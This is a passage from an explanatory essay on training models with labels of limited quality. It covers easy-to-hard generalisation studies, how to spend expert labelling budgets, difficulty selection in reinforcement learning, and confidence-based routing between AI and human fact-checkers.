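1. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a solver on worked solutions to the easy problems.
2. They trained an evaluator on solutions to the easy problems. It reads a solution line by line and estimates the probability that each step is correct. One version also judges the final answer.
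3. The solver wrote many solutions to each new problem, and the evaluator scored them.
4. The scores then served either to choose an answer or to reward the solver in reinforcement learning.

A hard problem may need more steps than an easy one without any single step being harder to check, so an evaluator trained only on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues mostly chose answers by weighted voting. A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, and weighted voting adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority vote would pick 12, but weighted voting picks 15 because its total is 1.3, compared with 0.4 for 12.

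A solver and evaluator of 34 billion parameters, trained on easy problems, got 52.5% of 500 test problems right using weighted voting among 1,024 solutions to each problem. A simple majority vote among 256 solutions from a solver of the same size, also trained on easy problems, got 46.0%. The advantage of weighted voting was greater on the harder levels, which is the best evidence in the study that the evaluator's judgement carries over from easy problems to hard ones.

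Sun and colleagues also tested this on programming, training a solver and an evaluator only on introductory exercises. A 34-billion-parameter solver fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with a single attempt and 10.7% when the evaluator chose the best of 16. On competition problems, its success rate rose from 0% to 3%.

Their other headline figure is for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter solver reached 34.0% on the same 500 mathematics problems, slightly above the previous best for this kind of training (33.0%), which had used labels from every level. However, the test mixes all five levels, so the overall score doesn't show how little accuracy changed on the hard problems. The table gives the solver's accuracy in per cent.

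| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, easy problems only | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Easy solutions, then reinforcement learning on easy problems with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Easy solutions, then reinforcement learning on all problems with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Easy solutions, then reinforcement learning on all problems with correct final answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

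Reinforcement learning with the evaluator added 9.7 points on the easy levels and 1.1 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard levels amounts to roughly three more of the 260 or so test problems at levels 4 and 5. With a different set of worked solutions, accuracy on the hard levels rose more, from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems. The solvers in the third and fourth rows were trained with different algorithms, and only the fourth practised on hard problems, but their scores are identical. When Sun and colleagues used the third row's algorithm on all the problems, accuracy on the hard levels fell to 10.7%, below where it had started. These experiments provide little support for using the evaluator to train solvers on hard problems, although it is useful for judging solutions to them.

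Supporters of training only on easy examples can point to the second and fifth rows. Solvers that learned from correct solutions or answers at every level solved slightly fewer hard problems than solvers that learned from the easy levels alone. Leaving out the hard labels at least did no visible harm.

But the experiment did use some labels for hard problems. Sun and colleagues chose which version of each solver to keep by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. A developer without answers to the hard problems would have to choose another way.

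### Difficulty as models experience it

A less favourable result came in November 2025. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, set aside human opinions of difficulty and ranked questions by how language models had done on them. They used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare test questions and the people who sit them. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker j has an ability θⱼ and each question i has a difficulty βᵢ, and the probability of a correct answer is

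P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

A model with ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. The abilities and difficulties are unknown beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by searching for the values that best fit a large record of right and wrong answers.

Kordi and colleagues took that record from a public leaderboard of language models. It covered six collections of questions, including ARC, GSM8k and MATH, with 4,354 to 5,870 models for each. They sorted each collection by difficulty and cut it into ten equal groups. Then they fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with each model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

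Training usually helped most on questions similar in difficulty to the training questions, and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group of questions improved on neighbouring groups, but the gains faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the gap was large, some models were less accurate than before fine-tuning. Transfer from hard to easy questions was no better. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones.

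Results varied by dataset. Training on ARC made almost no difference at any level of difficulty. On GSM8k, Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulty levels, while Llama models mostly did not.

Any single result in this study is weak evidence. A tenth of GSM8k's questions is about 130, so one question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and every training run used the same random seed. The decline with distance is better supported because it appears in several datasets and in models of different families and sizes.

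### Whether the studies conflict

Kordi and colleagues present their results as a direct challenge to the two 2024 studies, which they suggest overestimated transfer. The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons.

Suppose a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly before training and 41% after training on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues would measure this as a gain of one point, or almost no transfer. If training on hard questions would also have produced 41%, SGR is 100%. Both results are correct, because easy labels are barely worth collecting and hard labels would be no better. ARC may be such a case, since Hase and colleagues found almost complete recovery there and Kordi and colleagues found almost nothing to gain at any level.

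The difference in starting models makes this more likely. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been trained as assistants and knew how to answer a question. Llama-2-70b had not had that training, so it could learn something useful from even a few easy examples. If easy labels mainly help a model learn what the task is, they should help less when the model already understands it.

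The choice of baseline does not explain everything. Kordi and colleagues often found that models trained on hard questions gained more on other hard questions than models trained on easy ones did, so labels on harder questions were more useful for this purpose in at least some collections. They did not train and test on the same group, so the study has no exact equivalent of the hard-trained score in SGR, but groups next to each other in difficulty provide a rough one.

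Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how difficulty is measured. Difficulty for models has little to do with difficulty for people. The strongest correlation they found was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length in MATH. On the same problems, the correlation between model difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. The hardest group for models can therefore include questions that a person would find simple, and splitting questions by school grade leaves both sides with a mixture of questions that are easy and hard for models. Transfer between two such mixtures would look better than transfer from questions that are easy for models to questions that are hard for them.

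For a developer with human labellers, though, school grade may be the more relevant scale, because the policy leaves out examples that the labeller would get wrong. If most models get a question wrong but any adult can answer it, it belongs in the training set. The model-based scale fits better when the labeller is a smaller model. The choice of scale can't be the full explanation either, since Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with their own measure based on small models.

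The size of the gap probably matters more. Hase and colleagues mostly compared the easier part of a collection with the harder part, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth with the hardest. Transfer weakened as the gap grew in the chess puzzles, in the move from college questions to primary-school ones, and across Kordi and colleagues' ten difficulty groups. A developer who follows the policy should therefore try to include the hardest examples that the labeller can still get right, instead of the safest ones. How much this helps is uncertain. Hase and colleagues found that medium questions were usually only slightly better than easy ones as preparation for hard ones, and Kordi and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest problems.

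All of these studies used hard questions that somebody could label. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle, such as open problems in science.

### Longer problems and different forms

Easy examples can differ from hard ones in more than difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems to separate a change in complexity from a change in form. Each problem lists the steps of a task, how long each takes and which must wait for others. The goal is to find the shortest total time. If pasta takes ten minutes to boil and two to drain, and someone else spends five of those minutes laying the table, dinner is ready in twelve minutes. The answer is always the length of the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time.

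Counting the steps and the links between them gives a simple measure of a problem's complexity. Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 802 problems with a count of 14 or less and tested them on more complex ones as well. Accuracy on the more complex problems improved with three of the four training methods, including reinforcement learning, but not with fine-tuning on final answers alone. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' emphasis on steps. A model that learns how to trace a chain can trace a longer one, but a final answer such as "twelve minutes" doesn't show the model how to trace a chain.

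Lin and colleagues then wrote the same problems in ordinary language, as a list of the links in a graph, and as Python code. Models that learned to solve the graph or code version well often improved little on the ordinary-language version, and sometimes got worse. One model trained only on graphs had become good at finding the longest chain, but when given a plan in words, it added up the times of all the steps instead of looking for the longest chain.

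This matters because the examples that are easiest to label correctly often come in a different form from the ones people struggle to judge. A short program can compute the right answer for any number of graphs, but the harder requests are usually in ordinary language. The tax office's model in the earlier example might handle large companies' accounts well in a spreadsheet but badly in an email.

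A second stage of training closed much of the gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the problems in ordinary language, compared with 69.8% for one trained only on ordinary language for the same total number of steps. Reversing the order of the two stages lowered the score to 43.1%. The second stage rewarded the model for correct answers to problems in ordinary language, so a developer copying this method would still need some reliable labels for problems in the same form as the hard examples.

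## The case for spending expert labels on hard examples

A developer who trains mainly on easy examples may still need some reliable labels for hard ones. Experts can supply them, but they usually charge too much to label everything, so the developer has to choose which examples to send them.

Suppose an advice service for farmers wants a model that can tell from a photograph whether a moth is a pest. Volunteers have labelled 10,000 photographs. In 8,000 of them the species is distinctive, and the volunteers are right 95% of the time. The other 2,000 show pests and harmless moths that look almost alike, and the volunteers are right only 55% of the time on these. The easy photographs therefore have 400 wrong labels and the hard ones 900, so a fifth of the collection contains more than two thirds of the errors.

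The service can afford to have an entomologist relabel 1,000 photographs. If all of them are hard, an entomologist who is right 95% of the time would reduce the number of errors from about 450 to 50, removing 400. Relabelling 1,000 photographs chosen at random would remove only 80 errors, because about 800 of those photographs would be easy, and the entomologist is no more accurate than the volunteers on easy photographs.

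More generally, if the two labellers are equally good on easy examples,

errors removed = n × h × (e − w)

where n is the number of expert labels, h is the share of them that go to hard examples, and e and w are the accuracy of the expert and the weak labeller on hard examples. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks if the entomologist also struggles with the look-alikes.

| Entomologist's accuracy on hard photographs | Errors removed, 1,000 hard photographs | Errors removed, 1,000 random photographs |
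|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 80 |
| 75% | 200 | 40 |
| 55% | 0 | 0 |

Expert labels help much less if the experts are often wrong, which is a realistic worry. People with doctorates can be wrong 40% of the time on the physics questions that Hase and colleagues describe. An entomologist who was wrong that often on the look-alikes would remove only 50 errors, compared with 400 for one who was 95% accurate. The gain also shrinks if easy photographs are sent to the expert by mistake. If only half the photographs sent to the 95% accurate entomologist are really hard, the gain falls to 200.

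With good sorting and a good expert, the share of correct labels on the hard photographs rises from 55% to 75%. The service could also throw out the 1,000 hard photographs that the entomologist never saw, leaving 9,000 photographs with labels that are 95% correct on both the easy and the hard ones. Training only on easy photographs would provide equally accurate labels but no look-alikes to learn from.

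This calculation is about errors in the labels. The student's accuracy may improve by less, because a strong student may already ignore some of the volunteers' mistakes.

### Learning where two labellers differ

The service in this example knows which photographs are hard. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) proposed a way to learn this from examples that both labellers have labelled. Their method is for active learning, where a program chooses which examples to send for labelling. In their illustration, a junior doctor labels medical images cheaply but makes some mistakes, while a senior physician labels them well at a higher price. A second model, called a difference classifier, learns to predict which images the two doctors will label differently. The physician labels those, and the junior doctor labels the rest.

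If the difference classifier predicts a difference where there is none, the developer wastes a physician's label. If it misses a difference, one of the junior doctor's errors enters the training data. Missed differences are worse because they may all involve the same sort of image. Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that an ordinary difference classifier can therefore leave the final model biased no matter how many labels the developer collects. Their version puts a hard limit on missed differences, then sends the physician as few images as that limit allows.

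The method works in rounds.

1. The program considers every classifier that fits the labels so far about as well as the best one does. Where all these candidates agree on an image, it accepts their answer and asks nobody.
2. Both doctors label a sample of the images on which the candidates disagree, and the difference classifier trains on this sample.
3. The program draws a larger set of images. When the candidates disagree on one, it asks the physician if the difference classifier predicts a difference, and the junior doctor if not.
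4. The new labels rule out some candidates. The program halves its target for error and starts again.

Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final classifier ĥ satisfies

err(ĥ) ≤ err(h*) + ε

where h* is the best classifier of the type under consideration, and the developer chooses δ and ε. Error here means disagreement with the physician, so the guarantee is only as good as the physician's labels.

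The proof assumes that some difference classifier of the chosen type rarely misses a difference. This is easy to satisfy, because a classifier that always predicts a difference never misses one. But that classifier sends every disputed image to the physician, so it saves no physician labels. To save labels, a classifier must safely predict agreement on a good share of those images.

In one favourable case, where the classifiers are linear in d dimensions and the two labellers rarely differ, the main term in the number of expert labels falls from about d^(3/2) to about d. With 100 dimensions, that is a tenfold reduction, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst case, the method needs about as many expert labels as active learning without a weak labeller.

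Zhang and Chaudhuri describe a case in which the savings in expert labels mostly disappear, and the moths fit it well. If the weak labeller is mostly wrong near the boundary between the two classes, the difference classifier helps at first, but in later rounds the only images left are near the boundary, and the expert has to label almost all of them. The expert is then labelling the hard examples, as the policy recommends, but the weak labels do little to reduce the number of expert labels needed.

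The theory is also far from usable in practice. If the candidates disagree on half of all images and the target for ε is 1%, the proof's formula requires a training set of more than three million images with labels from both doctors. Such formulas usually overstate what is needed, but a developer can't use them to work out how many labels to buy.

*Trust Functions* describes a method that is similar to the difference classifier but more practical. A small network uses a weak language model's activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. The developer trains this network on questions with known answers, which can come from a different, easier dataset, and then trains the student only on the weak labels that score highest. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the selected labels were correct. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on them reached 87.1% accuracy,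 compared with 86.0% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% when trained on ground truth. On one harder set of mathematics problems, only 69% of the selected labels were correct. The network's predictions also got worse when the form of the task changed.

This filter discards doubtful labels without asking an expert about them. But it suggests that a small expert budget could also be used to find out where the weak labeller goes wrong, rather than to correct its errors one by one.

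### Weak labels first, then expert labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how best to divide a fixed budget between weak and expert labels. In their imaginary currency, an expert label cost $1 and, in the main experiments, a weak label cost $0.10. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the student was Llama-3 8B, a much larger model. Ground truth stood in for the expert, so the expert was never wrong. The tasks were yes/no versions of public language datasets, similar to those Burns and colleagues used.

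In the basic method, the student first trains on weak labels and then on expert labels for different examples. Weak labels are right often enough to teach the student roughly what the task is. Once the student has trained on enough of them, more weak labels add little, and money is better spent on expert labels.

The best way to divide the money between weak and expert labels depended on the budget. Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, since 64 expert labels were too few to train on. Between $256 and $512, a mixture did better than either kind alone. From about $1,024, the developer could afford enough expert labels to need almost no weak ones. Mallen and Belrose call these regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. At $257, the best mixture was about 90% weak labels, or roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 expert ones, so each kind took about half the money.

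These boundaries depend on the models. Better weak labels make the mixture less valuable, because the student needs less correction afterwards. Larger students also need fewer expert labels. On the MMLU exam, even 1,024 expert labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70B version's. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, although OpenAI's own training service may explain some of that result. If the trend holds, a small set of expert labels will achieve more with stronger students.

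### Choosing examples by the student's uncertainty

The basic method picks examples for the expert to label at random. Mallen and Belrose also tried uncertainty sampling, which sends the expert the examples the student is least sure about.

1. The student trains on the weak labels.
2. It then gives a probability p of "yes" for each example in a fresh pool.
3. The developer ranks the examples by entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the student is certain.
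4. The expert labels the examples at the top of the ranking, as far as the budget allows.
5. The student trains on those expert labels.

The table gives the best percentage accuracy for each budget, averaged over three datasets. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs. In the last column, the developer puts two solved examples in every prompt instead of using uncertainty sampling.

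| Budget | Basic method | Uncertainty sampling | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70 ± 2 | 70 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
| $257 | 77 ± 2 | 79 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 |
| $1,025 | 82 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 84 ± 1 |
| $4,097 | 87 ± 1 | 87 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |

Uncertainty sampling beat the basic method only at the $257 budget, by two points, and the ranges overlap. The best plan used no expert labels at $65 and no weak labels at $4,097, so only the middle two budgets test the method. When weak labels cost $0.50 each, uncertainty sampling lost its advantage at $257, scoring 62% against 63% for the basic method. At the other three budgets, putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt did better than uncertainty sampling. With uncertainty sampling, the developer also has to wait for the expert in the middle of training.

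The experiment therefore gives good support for buying some expert labels but weak support for using them on uncertain examples. One likely reason is that the student can be confident where its teacher is wrong. If the volunteers always mistake a certain harmless moth for a pest, a student trained on their labels will confidently repeat the mistake. Uncertainty sampling will then skip those photographs, even though they most need an entomologist's label.

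Random selection was also hard to beat in later experiments on other tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with selection by uncertainty when models learn from preferences between pairs of their own replies. The experiments covered helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, with reward models and language models as the judges. Choosing pairs by uncertainty brought negligible gains. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's replies are varied enough for a random sample to contain plenty of useful pairs.

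*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of scoring an example's difficulty in ordinary fine-tuning. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. Models trained on half of a dataset did about as well as models trained on all of it, so the datasets contained a lot of repetition. A developer who skips some examples in such a dataset loses little, whichever ones they are.

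Training on hard examples helped a translation model use prescribed technical terms in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026). With the amount of data fixed, the share of terms the model got right rose from 78.7% when all the examples were easy to 89.9% when all were hard. When only a quarter of the examples were hard, the model still achieved 71% of that gain. The largest improvement, 15.7 points, was in translation into Russian, a language missing from the terminology data. But using only hard examples beat a random selection by just 1.3 points, because the random selection already contained many hard examples. Targeting hard examples should help more when they are rare.

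### When the aim is a clean dataset

Using uncertainty to choose what experts label can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more when the goal is an accurately labelled dataset, regardless of how a student trained on it performs. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025), an AI model labels every example and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a small random sample, which lets the developer estimate how many errors would remain if experts also labelled every example above a given uncertainty threshold. The developer then sets the threshold so that, with 95% probability, no more than a chosen share of the final labels are wrong.

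This guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are bad, but experts then have to check more labels. In the extreme case Candès and colleagues describe, the model is confident whenever it is wrong and unsure whenever it is right, so experts would have to check nearly all the labels that were already correct.

With errors limited to 5%, the method saved 60% of the expert labels on ImageNet, a large image collection, and 14% on a set of news articles that GPT-4o had sorted by political bias. GPT-4o got 38% of the articles wrong, so experts had to correct at least 33% to meet the limit. Perfect uncertainty scores would have saved the other 67%, and 83% on ImageNet. GPT-4o's stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to its mistakes. Candès and colleagues raised the saving on the articles to 42% by training a small model to choose between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label for each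 article and re-estimate the uncertainty.

A simple cut-off on GPT-4o's stated uncertainty would have been risky. On headlines about global warming, accepting every label with less than 10% uncertainty would have avoided the need for 63% of the expert labels but left 10% of the dataset mislabelled, twice the 5% limit.

### Why a problem has to be neither too easy nor too hard

The strongest claims for hard examples come from reinforcement learning, where experts supply the correct answers. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each success with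 a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a model that solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.1 and 0.15 at p = 0.02. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 98% of the time is as unhelpful as one that it solves 2% of the time. More attempts can make a hard problem more useful. At p = 0.02, 64 attempts raise the chance of a mixed result to 0.73, but they use eight times as much computing.

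By this formula, problems of medium difficulty should be the most informative at the start. Harder ones can become more informative than these later, because p changes during training. A problem that starts at p = 0.1 becomes more informative as the model improves, while one that starts at p = 0.9 soon stops being informative.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested this on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and on a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them. They let each model try every GSM8K training problem five times, and ranked the problems by how often it succeeded. They then trained it on the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, the middle tenth or a random tenth, using the same number of training steps each time. The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

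| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for all four models. The explanation also fits the results for Qwen3-4B, where 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 19% on random problems and 4% on the easiest.

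The title still overstates the results. The large differences are between training on the hardest problems and training on the easiest. Compared with a random selection, the hardest problems added between one and five points. The advantage was larger on the swapping puzzle, at 4 to 15 points, but there each model trained on about a dozen problems and was tested on 125. The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, while the highest figure in the paper's tables is 40.3 points. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on part of the 2025 AIME competition only when it trained on the hardest problems, but the improvement was one problem out of 15.

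Gains of 34 to 40 points on school arithmetic are surprisingly large for models already trained to follow instructions. Some of the gain may come from learning to put answers in the format the grading program requires. If so, these problems were "hard" partly because of formatting rather than arithmetic.

Pikus and colleagues ranked the problems by marking the model's attempts, which requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool. This is a more serious difficulty for a developer with a limited budget, who would have to pay for all the labels to follow the method exactly. The selection would still save training time, but to save on labels, the developer would need to estimate difficulty some other way, such as by how often the model's attempts agree with each other.

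### How hard is too hard

Studies from 2026 found that training examples can be too hard to be useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports on three models trained on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Medium problems gave the best average scores, about half a point to a point above training on everything. Training only on hard problems lowered the three models' averages by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points. The hard problems included many that the model being trained never solved, and those provide no useful signal.

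Training on hard examples hurt small models most. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) tested a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH collection. Leaving the two hardest levels, 4 and 5, out of the training data raised the model's accuracy on level 4 problems from 24.9% to 29.0%. Shorter training doesn't explain the gain, because training on a random selection of the same size gave worse results than training on the full collection. For a model that weak, paying for expert answers to the hardest problems would have lowered accuracy.

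Training on hard problems can be worth the extra time. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models trained only on hard problems learned more slowly, but afterwards they were more likely to find at least one correct solution in 128 attempts at problems the original model had failed to solve. Easy problems produce larger updates to the model's weights, so including them in the training set can limit progress on hard ones.

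These results are easier to reconcile if "hard" means hard for the model at that point in its training. The hardest tenth of a collection of school arithmetic problems is within reach of a model with 4 billion parameters, but level 5 competition problems may be out of reach for one with 1.5 billion. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) supports this reading. Moving from medium problems to moderately harder ones during training improved the results, and moving on to still harder ones made them worse. A developer would therefore do better to buy expert answers in batches, checking between batches which problems the model can now sometimes solve, than to order answers to the hardest problems at the start.

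### When the expert's answer is wrong

Reinforcement learning of this kind relies on correct grading. Arithmetic problems have undisputed answers that a program can check, but an expert's answer to a very hard problem may be wrong. A mixed result doesn't show that the grading is right.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and on another 30% it gives the same wrong answer as the expert. The program rewards the attempts that match the expert and marks the correct ones as failures. The chance of a mixed result in eight attempts is 1 − 0.3⁸ − 0.7⁸, or 0.94, compared with 0.57 if the expert had been right. The wrong answer therefore makes the problem look more useful by that measure, but training on it makes the mistake more common.

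An error in an expert's answer key does more harm when the model sometimes makes the same error, because training then rewards it. If the model never gives the expert's wrong answer, all its attempts are marked wrong and it learns nothing from that example. Language models learn much of what they know from human writing, so they are likely to share some misconceptions with the people who write their answer keys.

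## The case for helping labellers judge hard examples

The fourth policy is to help weak labellers judge hard examples better instead of paying for expert labels. Its supporters argue that a labeller's accuracy depends on the information, tools and time available. An AI model can supply some of these. It can also label the examples it is sure of, which leaves people more time for the rest.

Suppose a museum is transcribing the logbooks of whaling ships. Software transcribes the neat pages reliably, so the museum uses it for those. It gives volunteers the water-stained pages, along with clear samples of the same captain's handwriting. The volunteers still make mistakes, but they can compare a smudged word with the samples instead of guessing from the smudge alone.

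### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both parts of this plan at Google DeepMind. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's assistant, Gemini, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as ground truth. The weak labellers were recruited online and not selected for skill at fact-checking.

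The AI rater was a Gemini model fine-tuned on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded attempts in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The majority verdict became the AI's label, and the share of attempts with that verdict became its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, the label was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.61.

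Under confidence-based routing, the developer accepts the AI's label when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise asks people to label the example. A threshold of 0.62 sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| People, individual ratings | 75.1 |
| People, majority vote | 80.6 |
| AI alone | 87.7 |
| AI, with people labelling the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3 |
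| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3 |

The AI was better than people overall, but asking people about some sentences still improved the labels. The reason is that only the routed sentences matter to the comparison. The other labels come from the AI either way, so they cancel out:

gain = r × (h − a)

where r is the share of examples routed to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and of the AI on that share. On the 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the gain was 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points, or about 30 more correct labels.

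The formula also gives the largest gain routing could achieve. If people had labelled all 280 routed sentences correctly, the gain would have been 0.146 × 39.5, or 5.8 points. Only 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in those sentences. The other 125 were in labels that the developer accepted without asking a person, and finding them would take a signal other than the AI's confidence.

Raising the threshold would catch more of the AI's mistakes, but it would also send people many sentences on which the AI does better than they do. Above a threshold of about 0.74, the combination no longer beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 using the same sentences they used to report the results, so the 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high. But a range of lower thresholds also produced gains, so the result doesn't depend on that exact value.

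### Evidence helps, but verdicts can mislead

The AI assistant was less accurate on the 280 sentences than the people it was meant to help. To find out whether any of its output was still useful, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw the AI's arguments for both verdicts.

The only help that significantly improved accuracy was showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. The selected quotations seem to have mattered, because raters who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time.

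Showing raters more of the AI's output led to over-reliance, where people follow an assistant into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. The table gives raters' accuracy, in per cent, when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
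| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The 45% follows from the other figures, since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 ≈ 69.8. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts therefore gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. This would help overall on sentences the AI nearly always gets right, but routing has already removed those. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the AI would have to be right at least 74% of the time for verdicts to help more than quotations.

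Quotations are less likely to mislead because the rater still has to decide what they show. Suppose a sentence claims that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds a source that reads "work finished in 1932, and the first cars crossed the following spring". The AI may wrongly mark the sentence accurate, and a rater who sees that mark may not read the whole quotation. With only the quotation to go on, the rater has to compare the dates and may notice the problem. A program also checked that every quotation matched its source word for word, so the AI could choose a poor passage but not invent one.

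Simple precautions didn't prevent over-reliance. Raters saw an on-screen warning that the verdicts could be wrong. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but they still followed the AI's mistakes. A verdict shown alone did less damage than one shown with reasoning or a confidence score, so the supporting material may have helped make wrong verdicts persuasive.

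### Practice removed the benefit

The jump from 89.3% to 91.3% overstates how much the quotations helped. Raters from all the earlier rounds could take part in the 91.3% run, so many of them had practised. The comparison between the ten groups is fairer, because Jain and colleagues had spread the experienced raters evenly among them. In that comparison, quotations added six points. By the formula, that is 0.146 × 6, or about 0.9 points over the whole collection. Practice could account for much of the remaining 1.1 points.

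A later round supports this explanation. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing the uncertain sentences to these raters gave a combined accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, which is no real difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

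One plausible reason is that quotations mainly help beginners who search badly, while practised raters can find the same sources unaided. The AI's verdicts were no more accurate than before, so the better raters had more correct judgements to lose by following them. The results support the view that the limit on what a labeller can judge can be raised, but here practice raised it at least as much as the assistant did. Developers should therefore retest any form of help as labellers gain experience.

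### When people are no better on the uncertain cases

Routing depends on people being more accurate than the AI on the examples they receive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up that Jain also worked on, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people often lack this advantage on harder material. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering science, reading comprehension, factual search and deception detection. They left one source out of the routing tests because the AI, GPT-5-mini, scored 98.3% on it without help.

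On the rest, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

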